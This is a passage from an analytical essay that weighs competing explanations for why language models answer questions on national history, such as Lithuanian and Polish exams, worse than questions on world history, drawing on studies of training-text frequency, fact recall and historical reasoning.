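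A small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. Takase and Honda estimate that Llama 3.1 was trained on 274 billion tokens of Japanese, though Japanese made up only 1.8% of the total. If two corpora have the same share of English but one is ten times larger, the larger one probably contains far more about Lithuania. The English share alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model can know about a country, and comparisons should use the amount of text where possible.

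Takase and Honda's results for Japanese suggest that the amount of training text matters. Sarashina2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 16 times as much Japanese text as Qwen2.5 32B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. After post-training, Qwen scored higher on school mathematics in English, by 87% to 76%, but Sarashina scored higher on two sets of questions about Japan, by 52% to 27% and by 68% to 50%. Qwen was slightly ahead on a third set, which was multiple-choice, by 84% to 82%, perhaps because choosing an answer is easier than producing one.

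Across all the models compared, scores on Japanese culture rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation spent on Japanese text. This relationship explained 57% of the variation in scores, and other differences between the models may explain much of the rest.

### How fact frequency predicts recall in OLMo

The evidence so far concerns how much text there is, but a model might still learn a fact from a few pages. To test this, researchers need both a model and the corpus it trained on. The Allen Institute for AI has released both for its OLMo models, whose corpus, Dolma, is mostly in English. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during pretraining, up to step 400,000, when the model had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

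Liu and colleagues used 1,197 facts in twelve languages. Each fact connects two names, such as a country and its capital or a person and their place of death. The model received three solved examples and a question such as "Where is France's capital located?", then wrote the answer itself. The researchers marked the answer correct if it contained the expected name.

To measure how often each fact appears, Liu and colleagues counted the Dolma documents that contained both names as written in the language in question. This measure is crude. It counts a hotel list that mentions both France and Paris, even if the list doesn't include the fact that Paris is the capital. French and English also share many names, so the count for France and Paris mixes documents in both languages. When they removed all such shared pairs, their results hardly changed.

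At the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was weak after 10,000 steps but reached 0.95 by step 30,000. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 improves recall about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If that holds for history, adding 90 documents about an obscure uprising that appears in only 10 could improve recall as much as adding 900 about a better-known one that appears in 100.

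However, the figure of 0.93 overstates how well frequency predicts recall. A probability of recall is an average over a group of facts, which hides the exceptions. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether individual facts would be recalled, using the threshold number of documents that best separated recalled facts from the rest in each language. The threshold ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, and was 108 in English. They report that these thresholds classified 60% to 84% of the facts correctly and conclude that frequency is a strong predictor in many languages.

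Their error counts are less favourable. The table below omits facts whose names are the same in two or more of the languages, which lowers some of the thresholds. Its last column shows how often a rule would be right if it ignored frequency and always predicted "recalled" for English, French and Spanish and "not recalled" for the others.

| Language | Facts recalled (%) | Threshold (documents) | Threshold rule right (%) | Rule without frequency right (%) |
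|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.7 | 108 | 82.2 | 81.7 |
| French | 60.4 | 19 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Spanish | 53.3 | 5 | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| Catalan | 40.4 | 2,506 | 60.4 | 59.6 |
| Turkish | 37.5 | 3,068 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Russian | 31.0 | 201 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| Chinese | 26.3 | 502 | 74.6 | 73.7 |
| Ukrainian | 22.3 | 219 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Korean | 20.0 | 402 | 80.1 | 80.0 |
| Japanese | 18.4 | 352 | 81.8 | 81.6 |
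| Arabic | 17.5 | 3,485 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Greek | 16.6 | 483 | 83.5 | 83.4 |

The threshold adds five points in Spanish, two in French and about one or less in every other language. In Arabic, only one fact lies above the threshold of 3,485 documents, so that figure is not the number OLMo needs to learn a fact in Arabic.

Frequency still makes a difference. In Russian, the model recalled 81% of the facts above the threshold (17 of 21) and 30% of those below it. In English, it recalled 83% of the facts above the threshold and 39% of those below it (7 of 18). With only 18 facts below the English threshold, almost everything in the test was common in English text. This limits what the study can show about the national-history gap, because the explanation for that gap depends on what happens to facts that are rare in English text.

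### Facts that cross from one language to another

Of the 210 facts that OLMo recalled in Arabic, 209 fell below the threshold. Most facts in languages with other scripts appeared in very few Dolma documents or in none, so the model must often have reached the answer some other way. Liu and colleagues attribute these successes mainly to cross-lingual transfer, in which a model answers in one language using a fact it learned in another, here usually English.

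To support this, they compared the numbers OLMo uses internally to represent a question with those for the same question in English. The two sets were more alike for the rare facts it recalled than for those it missed. Transfer also seems to happen early. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model could answer more than 60% of these questions within the first 20,000 training steps.

Transfer between languages appears to be limited. If it worked well, a few good English pages could serve every language, which would be a serious problem for the training-text explanation. The successes were concentrated in questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is in or which religion a person belonged to. A model can often guess those, so some of the apparent transfer may be luck. On places of birth, where guessing hardly helps, OLMo got almost nothing right in Arabic. The name of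 a Lithuanian official or the site of a battle is similarly hard to guess.

A model can transfer a fact from English to another language only if it knows the fact in English. OLMo could almost always answer in English whatever it answered in another language, which suggests that little knowledge moved from other languages into English. If only Lithuanian pages mention an event, a model like OLMo may have no English knowledge of it.

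### Why small models lose rare facts first

Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected push of training towards a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. Training constantly reinforces a fact found in 10,000 documents, but one found in only ten can fade during the long stretches between appearances.

A model's limited capacity makes this worse. If storing a fact reduces the model's prediction error by the same amount each time the fact appears, then storing a fact that appears 10,000 times reduces the total error a thousand times as much as storing one that appears ten times. A training procedure that minimises total error will therefore tend to store the most common facts first, then less common ones until the capacity runs out.

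A simple formula gives an idea of where it runs out. Badhe and colleagues note that facts in web text roughly follow a power law, with a few very common facts and a great many rare ones. In the simplest version, the fact in place *r* on a list from commonest to rarest appears *A*/*r* times, where *A* is the number of appearances of the commonest fact. A model with room for *N* facts would then keep those that appear at least

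*A*/*N*

times. With ten times the room, it could keep facts that are ten times rarer. Real training is messier, and nobody should expect a sharp cut-off, but the formula shows why a smaller model would lose local history before it lost the French Revolution.

Badhe and colleagues cite experiments that are consistent with this. When capacity was limited, models learned general rules in preference to individual facts, and larger models used their extra parameters to store more facts. The survey also describes theoretical work on how models store many features in overlapping form, which degrades rare features the most.

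When Kostiuk and colleagues asked the Lithuanian exam questions in English, the gap was about 10 points wider for the small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 than for the large ones. This is some evidence that a shortage of text is not the only cause, because models in the same family train on largely the same text. But the difference in each family is about as large as its margin of error, and a larger model may also be better at working out an answer.

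### Two events on their way into a model

Comparing two events shows how the losses combine. A crowd in Paris stormed the Bastille in 1789. In 1893, in the Lithuanian town of Kražiai, Cossacks attacked Catholics who were defending their church against the Russian authorities' order to close it. Every Lithuanian pupil is likely to learn about Kražiai, but few pupils elsewhere do. The page counts below are invented for illustration. The only figure taken from data is the 19-fold difference between the rates for English and Lithuanian, which is the difference in weight estimated above for Llama 3.1.

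| Pages that give the year of the event | Bastille, in English | Kražiai, in English | Kražiai, in Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the web | 400,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After the crawler fetches half | 200,000 | 50 | 500 |
| After developers keep 1 English page in 5 and 1 Lithuanian page in 95 | 40,000 | 10 | 5 |

The web has about 360 times as many pages about the Bastille as about Kražiai, and in the corpus the ratio rises to about 2,700. Most of the increase comes from the last step, which removes nearly all the Lithuanian pages.

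Suppose a small model retains only facts that appear in at least 100 documents. It learns the year the Bastille fell but misses Kražiai, which appears in 10 English documents and 5 Lithuanian ones. A larger model that needs only 12 documents can learn about Kražiai if it combines what it reads in the two languages, but not if it treats them separately.

If the developers had kept Lithuanian pages at the English rate, the corpus would contain 110 documents about Kražiai. Even the small model could then learn the year, provided it combined information across languages. In this example, the web had enough text, and the developers' choices created the shortage. If the whole web had only 20 pages about an event, even keeping all of them would not be enough for the small model, unless the developers repeated them many times.

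### Objections to the training-text explanation

The 1,197 facts in the OLMo study include no dates, battles or treaties, which a school history exam would cover. Capitals and continents make up 424 of them, while only 114 concern where somebody was born or died. Lithuanian was not among the study's twelve languages. The link between frequency and recall is likely to extend to history, because it does not seem specific to capitals, but its strength could be quite different. A model can also work out many historical facts from their causes and consequences, which would make frequency matter less.

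Models may recall frequently mentioned facts better partly because those facts are easier for other reasons. Famous places tend to have short, familiar names, whereas a tokeniser designed around English may break a Lithuanian name into many pieces, each of which the model has to get right. Common facts also have more related facts from which a model can infer the answer. Comparing recall of the same facts across languages helps a little to separate frequency from ease. OLMo recalled 82% of the facts in English and 17% in Greek, but it also reads and writes Greek worse than English, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency either.

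Liu and colleagues acknowledge that showing cause and effect would take a controlled change to the corpus. Researchers could, for example, add invented facts to the corpus, each in 10, 100 or 1,000 documents, then train a model on it and see which facts the model learned. They could make the rare facts as easy as the common ones because all of them would be invented.

The higher scores on ancient periods in HiST-LLM are harder to explain by a shortage of text, because people write far more about recent periods. In the Wikipedia articles that Samoilenko and colleagues studied, 60% to 80% of the dates, depending on the edition, fell after 1800, and very few fell before 1500.

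Defenders of the training-text explanation can reply that the amount of text per fact is what matters. Historians have written much more about the nineteenth century than about the Neolithic, but they have also recorded far more separate facts about it, and most of those may appear in only a few documents. This would also explain the low scores on Poitou, since a forge in a French village can be as rare in the corpus as anything in Lithuania. The reply is reasonable, but it changes the theory, because the size of the country and the language of the corpus then matter only through their effect on how often each fact appears.

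The theory also becomes hard to refute if its defenders can adjust it after every result. They can attribute a wide gap to scarce text, and GPT-4o's small gap to a larger model or corpus. To rule this out, researchers would have to count the relevant documents before looking at the scores. They could do this for the Lithuanian exam questions with OLMo and Dolma, then compare national and general questions whose answers appear about equally often. If scarce text is the cause, most of the gap should disappear in that comparison. If OLMo still did much worse on the national questions, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps how the model retrieves what it has learned.

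## The case that the facts are stored but hard to recall

Calderon and colleagues argue that many of the errors researchers have attributed to missing knowledge are failures of recall. In one of their examples, a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where the band Oasis played its first concert, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band first played there. The Third Statute of Lithuania may be a similar case.

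### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions on each. Every fact connects two things mentioned in an article's opening paragraph. For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, they give it the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and have it continue. These passages average about 100 words. In a second version, the passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name, because a model trained to answer questions may otherwise continue the passage sensibly without giving the name. Thinking is off in both versions.

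The recall test leaves out the passage. Two questions ask who the bassist was, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. Two more reverse this and ask which band Paterson formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

Each model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the answers. With *c* correct and *i* incorrect answers, the grade for a question is

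*c*/(*c* + *i*),

and the model passes if the grade is above one half. It has encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions, which Calderon and colleagues ask both with and without thinking. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles, which are the columns of this table. It covers eight of the 13 models, with figures in percent of facts.

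| Model | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled | Not encoded, but answered with thinking | Not encoded, not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
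| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues put the share that these models could not recall without thinking at 25% to 33%, though their detailed results give 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 27B had no such training and were only instructed to reason step by step, which recovered about a third of these facts in GPT-4.1 and a fifth in Gemma 3 27B.

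Larger Gemma 3 models store more facts, which leaves more that they can fail to recall. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts missing altogether falls steeply, while the share that is stored but can't be recalled more than doubles.

The definitions exaggerate the contrast because passing one question out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of the six questions independently would appear to encode 98% of the facts but know only 52% of them, even though it was no worse at recall than at completing passages. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller. A fairer comparison uses only the two direct questions. GPT-5 passed both for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and the remaining 17% is about half the failure rate when all four questions are required. This lower figure is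 more relevant to history tests, because an exam question usually tests a fact from only one direction.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

The rest of the world rarely looks up most of what a Lithuanian pupil learns about Lithuania. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without generating reasoning first, but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was wider than the encoding gap in all but the three smallest Gemma models, out of 13 models tested.

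These figures support the recall explanation, but encoding scores near 100% leave little room for a gap between popular and rare facts. The relative difference is clearer in the failure rates. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, eleven times as many, while its recall failures rose only from 15% to 37%. The elevenfold ratio is very rough because it is based on about 2 popular facts and 24 rare ones. Still, if missing facts are so much more common on little-read Wikipedia pages than on well-read ones, they may be common among facts that never reached Wikipedia.

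Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, 9 points lower than for the direct ones. When the models could choose from four options, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as easy for the other four. The models could often recognise an answer that they could not produce. Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

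### Does thinking retrieve a memory or work out an answer?

The gains from thinking are evidence for the recall explanation if thinking mostly helps models retrieve stored facts. If it mostly helps them work out answers, the gains instead support the view that models are weak at reasoning about history.

Models trained to think became more consistent when they did so, giving the right answer in a larger share of their attempts. This counts against another explanation that Calderon and colleagues consider, that thinking might only make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. In that case the models should have become less consistent. Several Gemma models did become less consistent when asked to reason step by step, so luck may explain much of their gain.

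Calderon and colleagues then point out that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts but less than 20% of those that the models had not encoded, as would be expected if thinking helps models retrieve stored facts. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because strong models had encoded nearly everything. For Gemini 3 Pro, it depends on about 40 facts. A model that lacks a fact also probably lacks the related facts from which it might infer the answer, as Calderon and colleagues partly concede.

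Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Thinking to Recall*. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. On a second set, built from simple templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. The filler contains no reasoning, so the gain must come from the extra computation the model performs as it processes more text. Writing the sentence once helped less, and on SimpleQA Verified more than about 2,000 tokens of filler reduced accuracy.

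Thinking did better than filler text, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute the difference to related facts that the model writes down as it thinks. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered wrongly with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off again and supplied the list, without the statement that revealed the answer. The model answered correctly, but it failed when given meaningless text of similar length instead.

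The names come from memory, but putting rulers in order and counting to ten also takes a little historical reasoning. Many exam questions are like this. A pupil who has forgotten when a treaty was signed may narrow down the date by remembering which king signed it and when he reigned. On balance, the evidence favours recall as the main effect, because filler alone helps and questions labelled as needing several steps gained no more from thinking than simple ones did. However, only about a tenth of the questions had that label, and none of the tests was specifically about history.

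When a model thinks, it may also invent the related facts. This risk should be greater for obscure subjects, because a model that knows little about nineteenth-century Lithuania, for example, has fewer true facts to help it recall the answer and more opportunities to make something up. On SimpleQA Verified, 41% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Harder questions produce more invented facts and more wrong answers, which could explain the gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

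Models also do not automatically reason in ways that help them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model already trained to reason, to "think step-by-step" raised its recall by just over one point on two sets of general-knowledge questions. The same instruction did not help with mathematics. The improvement is tiny, but it suggests that training for mathematics had not taught the model to recall facts as well as it could. Further training with rewards for correct answers improved recall.

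### Where recall breaks down between languages

The questions discussed so far were in English. A model that answers in Lithuanian can fail at more steps, and several research groups have examined models' internal calculations to find those steps. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent the text. A technique called the logit lens converts the numbers at any layer into the word the model would produce if the calculation stopped there.

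*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama 2 7B answers a question in Chinese about the capital of Canada. In the earlier layers, up to about the twelfth, the model identifies the type of answer needed, here a capital. From there to about layer 28, it retrieves the answer, and "Ottawa" appears in English. In the last few layers it switches to Chinese, and the Chinese word for Toronto ranks above the right answer. The model fails in the same way on a question in Chinese about the capital of West Germany, which is slightly closer to a test of historical knowledge.

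The English in the middle layers reflects the training text. In BLOOM, whose corpus is only 31% English, the words in those layers came from a mixture of European languages.

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each step fails in Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in the Lithuanian exam study. The questions, in English and five other languages, covered topics such as currencies, religions and musicians' instruments. The model got 21% of the multilingual questions right. In 22% of the wrong answers, the correct English word had appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to translate it into the other language. In the remaining 78%, the correct English word never became the top candidate.

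This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who identify the final switch as the main point of failure. But Lu and colleagues counted every error, while Wang and colleagues studied questions that the model could answer in English, which excluded most of the facts that it lacked or could not find.

A model may fail to recall a fact that it has stored. Lu and colleagues found that questions in other languages activated the English lookup less strongly. To strengthen it, they added to the model's internal numbers an average pattern taken from successful prompting with worked examples. A second adjustment, taken from translation tasks, strengthened the final switch and raised its success rate from 40% to 68%. Together, the two raised accuracy by an average of 19 points. The same general patterns were used for all the facts and languages, so they are unlikely to have supplied the answers, and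 the model must already have stored many of the facts it had failed to give.

Training can achieve something similar. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 7B would retrieve "London" internally for a question in Spanish and then fail to produce "Londres". They trained it on factual questions in twelve languages, rewarding correct answers in each language and adding a bonus when all twelve were correct. They then tested it on a different set of facts, for which it had to write the answers itself. Accuracy rose from 13% to 19% in ten languages that the training had not included, and from 8% to 21% in Arabic, which it had included. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that unreliable access matters more than missing knowledge. English answers also improved, so some of the gain may come from answering questions better in general. The 19% is also still far below the 63%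 that the model scored in English before the training.

Recall can also fail at the first step, if the model does not connect a name in one language with its equivalent in another. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely give consistent answers across languages when this connection fails. For example, the town of Kražiai is Kroże in Polish, and a model that treats the two names as different places may have learned about the 1893 attack under only one name.

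Different writing systems make such failures more likely. According to *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), the barrier between languages often comes from a difference in script, and it persists in large models that think in English before they answer. Lithuanian uses the Latin alphabet, so it should be less affected than Ukrainian or Kazakh in Cyrillic. Thinking in the language of the question helps only to a limited extent. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), it raised performance on two tests by 7% and 6%, compared with 16% and 15% when the model answered by way of another language.

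### How far the argument reaches national history

Failures to recall facts across languages can explain why a model does worse in Lithuanian than in English. They explain much less of the national-history gap, because most models also had that gap when Kostiuk and colleagues asked their exam questions in English. Putting the answer into the language of the question should hardly matter on that exam anyway, since the model only has to give a letter. The recall explanation could still hold if the model learned some Lithuanian facts from Lithuanian pages and cannot recall them when asked in English.

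WikiProfile provides little evidence about obscure national history. Its facts almost certainly come from the English edition of Wikipedia, because the printed examples are in English and Calderon and colleagues sorted the articles by a list from that edition. They also looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so that even small models would have something to recall. The 95% to 98% figure therefore applies to well-documented facts, and the researchers caution that it may not hold outside Wikipedia.

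Major English reference works document region-anchored facts about a country, while region-embedded facts are recorded mainly in local or specialised sources. The Cossack attack on the church at Kražiai is a region-anchored fact if English encyclopedias cover it. The names of most of the villagers who stood trial afterwards are probably region-embedded. Even if models have encoded every fact in a sample from English Wikipedia, that cannot show they have encoded region-embedded facts.

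Model size is another difficulty. The national-history gap is clearest in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which lies between Gemma 3 4B and 12B in size. Without thinking, the 4B model failed to recall 33% of the WikiProfile facts despite having encoded them, and it had not encoded another 57%. For the 12B model, the figures were 40% and 36%. If Llama 3.1 8B is similar, missing facts are at least as serious a problem for it as poor recall, even for facts that English Wikipedia covers. Poor recall is the main problem in the strongest models, which have the smallest gaps on history exams.

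But those exams are multiple-choice, and models recognise answers better than they produce them. GPT-4o's 2-point gap on the Lithuanian exam may therefore understate the gap a student would find with open questions. Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point difference between popular and rare facts appeared when it had to write the answers. Nobody has compared national and world history using open questions with models this strong, but if the recall explanation is right, the gap should be wider than on multiple-choice exams.

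A more decisive test would repeat the WikiProfile procedure with passages from Lithuanian textbooks and local histories. If a model could complete those passages but not answer exam questions about them, poor recall would be the likely cause. If it could not complete them either, the facts would probably be missing. Calderon and colleagues designed their automated procedure for use on other collections of text. Profiling one frontier model on all their questions costs about $500, so the main expense would be checking the Lithuanian questions.

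### Thin training text as a cause of poor recall

Even if the test showed that models had stored the facts, the training text could still be responsible for the wrong answers. Rare facts may be hard to recall because they appear only a few times in the training text, in one kind of sentence. Liu and colleagues found a link between fact frequency and correct answers, but they asked questions without separately testing whether the facts were encoded, so their result is consistent with either poor recall or missing knowledge.

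Experiments with controlled training text make the connection more convincing. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model trained on facts written only as plain statements could almost never supply them when the request took another form. It succeeded 0% of the time when the request was a list and 2% when it was a statement ending in a colon. When the researchers rewrote 5% of the facts as requests and left the tested facts as plain statements, success on the tested facts rose to 38% for lists and 72% for statements ending in a colon. Rewriting the 5% as differently worded statements instead produced success rates of only 0.3% and 6%.

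The model lacked practice in retrieving that kind of fact, and a few examples about other facts provided much of it. The web has far more quizzes about the French Revolution than about the Grand Duchy of Lithuania. This difference matters little if the skill carries over from one country's history to another's, but if it doesn't, a model could store Lithuanian facts and still be unable to recall them. The experiment did not test transfer between such different subjects.

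Varied text about the fact itself seems to help too. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites earlier work in which models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented such facts in several sentence patterns. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated sentence were worse at applying a fact or combining it with others than models trained on restatements and question-answer pairs. The models trained on the repeated sentence often gave answers that were only approximately right.

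Paraphrasing does not always help, however. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating the same text stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then hurt performance, while using nine paraphrases kept improving it until about 40. Paraphrases helped only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and were slightly harmful in a model with 1 billion. The advantage also nearly disappeared when each training step included more unrelated text, as large-scale pretraining normally does.

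A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about Kražiai would therefore gain little from copying the same encyclopedia article a hundred times. If the model had already stored what happened there, a few dozen exam questions and answers on Lithuanian history might do more, even without mentioning Kražiai.

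## The case that historical reasoning is what fails

Some exam questions require reasoning as well as recall. To tell which of two passages from a chronicle describes the later events, for example, a candidate has to work out what each passage is about, find something in it that points to a date, and compare the two. Trzoss and colleagues tested models on the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam. They argue that on the hardest questions, today's models go wrong in this kind of reasoning.

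### Eight models and the Matura

The Matura tests reasoning more directly than the multiple-choice exams do, because candidates write out many answers and almost every question comes with sources to interpret. Trzoss and colleagues used the official history papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025, which together have 112 short-answer questions, about half on Polish history and half on world history. Some questions need only a name, while others need a few sentences of argument about a text, map, photograph or table. Each paper ends with an essay of at least 600 words.

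The researchers gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI every question three times, in Polish and without worked examples. They marked the answers by the official guidelines, and an experienced Matura examiner checked the marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% overall and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.2%. Polish students averaged 44.1% over the three years, and every model placed at or above the 94th percentile of students.

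These totals somewhat overstate the models' performance. A student writes one essay, worth a quarter of the marks, but the models wrote on all three topics in each paper, so essays make up half of their marks. Seven of the eight models got nearly full marks on the essays. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 86% on the 2023 paper with full marks on every essay, so it scored only about 72% on the short answers.

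The essay marks are also weak evidence about reasoning. Some exam topics require candidates to dispute a claim, such as that wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 wrongly agreed with such claims two thirds of the time, but those essays averaged 14.68 points out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for essays that took the right side.

Short answers separate the models better. The gaps between world and Polish history scores, calculated from these answers alone, are negligible for the top two models and up to 10.8 points for the others. Grok 4 scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. With about 56 questions in each group, the method used above for the Lithuanian exam gives that 6-point gap a margin of error of about 8 points. Even a gap of 10.8 points could be due to chance in a model that scores around 80%. Almost all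 the models scored lower on Polish history, but they all answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent.

The gap could also arise because the Polish questions were harder. The Lithuanian study lacked students' marks on each question, but these are available for the Matura. *Sprawozdanie za rok 2024* (Kowalczyk, Palkij and Suski, 2024), the official report on that year's exam, gives them for 14,073 candidates. The first 20 tasks run from antiquity to the years between the world wars. By curriculum topic, 11 of their questions are on Poland and 19 are on the rest of the world. Students averaged 41% on the Polish questions and 43% on the others. Two more questions, on Napoleon and the Poles, belong to both groups. The Polish questions were therefore not much harder, at least for people who went to school in Poland.

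### Two kinds of error

Trzoss and colleagues read through the short answers that earned no marks, 215 out of 2,688, and found two recurring errors.

Trzoss and colleagues call one of these failures source decontextualization. The model treats a source as plain information about the world instead of as a document somebody wrote at a particular time. Their example is the 2024 paper's question about two chronicle passages. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 got it right, and the other six models failed it in all three attempts. According to Trzoss and colleagues, those six compared the content of the passages and ignored the context in which the author was writing.

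The other error is temporal disorientation, in which a model names the right people or ideas but puts them in the wrong period or order. One question from 2025 cites a treaty that created a military force and asks whether a second source describes what became of that force. The models averaged 42% on it, and many of their answers were partly plausible but put the events in the wrong period.

From such cases, Trzoss and colleagues conclude that models lack the reasoning here, not the facts. Their best evidence is probably a different question from 2025, which gives extracts from three documents and asks which is the oldest. *Zasady oceniania rozwiązań zadań* (2025), the official marking key from Poland's Central Examination Board (CKE), identifies them as the constitutions of the United States (1787), Poland (1791) and France (1795). The models recognised the documents. Both Gemini models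 and Grok 4 got the point every time, GPT-5.4 got it once in three attempts, and the other four never did. One of those four was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top scorer on the whole exam, which is unlikely to have failed because it lacked the date of the US constitution.

The chronicle question is much weaker evidence. It concerns the order of the events described, and candidates must justify their answer with information from both passages, so comparing the contents is not obviously a mistake. Kowalczyk and colleagues list it under the reigns of Poland's first dynasty, the Piasts, up to 1138. A candidate who can't tell which ruler a passage is about can't put the events in order, however carefully they read. Students scored 22% on this question and the models 25%, although the models were far ahead on the rest of the exam. Both groups therefore mostly lacked the knowledge or skill this question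 requires, whichever it is.

### Why weak reasoning alone does not produce a gap

Polish and world history questions on the Matura use the same formats and marking rules. A model that reads sources badly should therefore lose marks on both.

Suppose that each question needs one fact and one piece of reasoning. The model has the fact with probability *k* and reasons correctly with probability *r*, so it gets the question right with probability *kr*. If *k* is higher for world history than for Polish history but *r* is the same for both, the gap is

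*r*(*k*<sub>world</sub> − *k*<sub>Polish</sub>).

A model that knows world history and Polish history equally well has no gap between its scores, even if it reasons terribly. If it knows one better than the other, worse reasoning makes the gap smaller. For example, if the model knows 95% of the facts for world history and 85% for Polish history, the gap is 10 points with perfect reasoning and 7 points when *r* is 0.7.

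Defenders of the reasoning explanation have a good reply, which is that a model often needs either the fact or the reasoning and not both. If it remembers when a famous document appeared, it doesn't have to work out the date from the wording. With an obscure Polish document, it does. In that case, the model is right with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*, and the gap becomes

(1 − *r*)(*k*<sub>world</sub> − *k*<sub>Polish</sub>).

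Now weak reasoning does widen the gap. With the same knowledge as before, the gap is 1 point when *r* is 0.9 and 7 points when *r* is 0.3. This could explain why the two strongest models have almost no gap. But the gap is still zero if the model knows both histories equally well, so weak reasoning can expose a shortage of knowledge but can't cause the gap on its own.

Reasoning could create a gap by itself only if *r* were lower for Poland. The Polish questions might involve more steps. Or models may have read thousands of discussions of how to interpret the American constitution but very few of how to interpret a Piast chronicle, and so have had less practice reasoning about Polish history. The second possibility seems plausible, but it is a version of the training-text explanation in which the text has too few examples of argument, rather than too few facts.

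Not all of the difficult questions in the Polish study concern Poland. Two of the three constitutions are foreign. Another question that sharply divided the models, with an average score of 54%, was whether two sources refer to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles. A weakness on questions like these would also lower the world history score.

### Errors about communist Poland

The models scored nearly full marks on antiquity and differed most on the twentieth century, particularly on the Polish People's Republic, the communist state that lasted until 1989. Trzoss and colleagues report that temporal disorientation was especially common in answers about this period. But missing knowledge is also a likely problem in this part of the exam, since few people outside Poland care about the details of its domestic politics under communism.

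A 2023 question asks candidates to use their own knowledge to judge whether two sources belong to the same propaganda campaign. A model that knows little about the campaigns has little to reason with. A 2024 question asks for the message of a drawing in its historical context. If a model explains the drawing sensibly but connects it with events of the wrong decade, a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model is bad at chronology or never learned the date.

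Asking for the dates separately would help tell these apart, but Trzoss and colleagues do not report doing so. The constitution question avoids the problem only because its dates are well known.

### Research questions about China's imperial examinations

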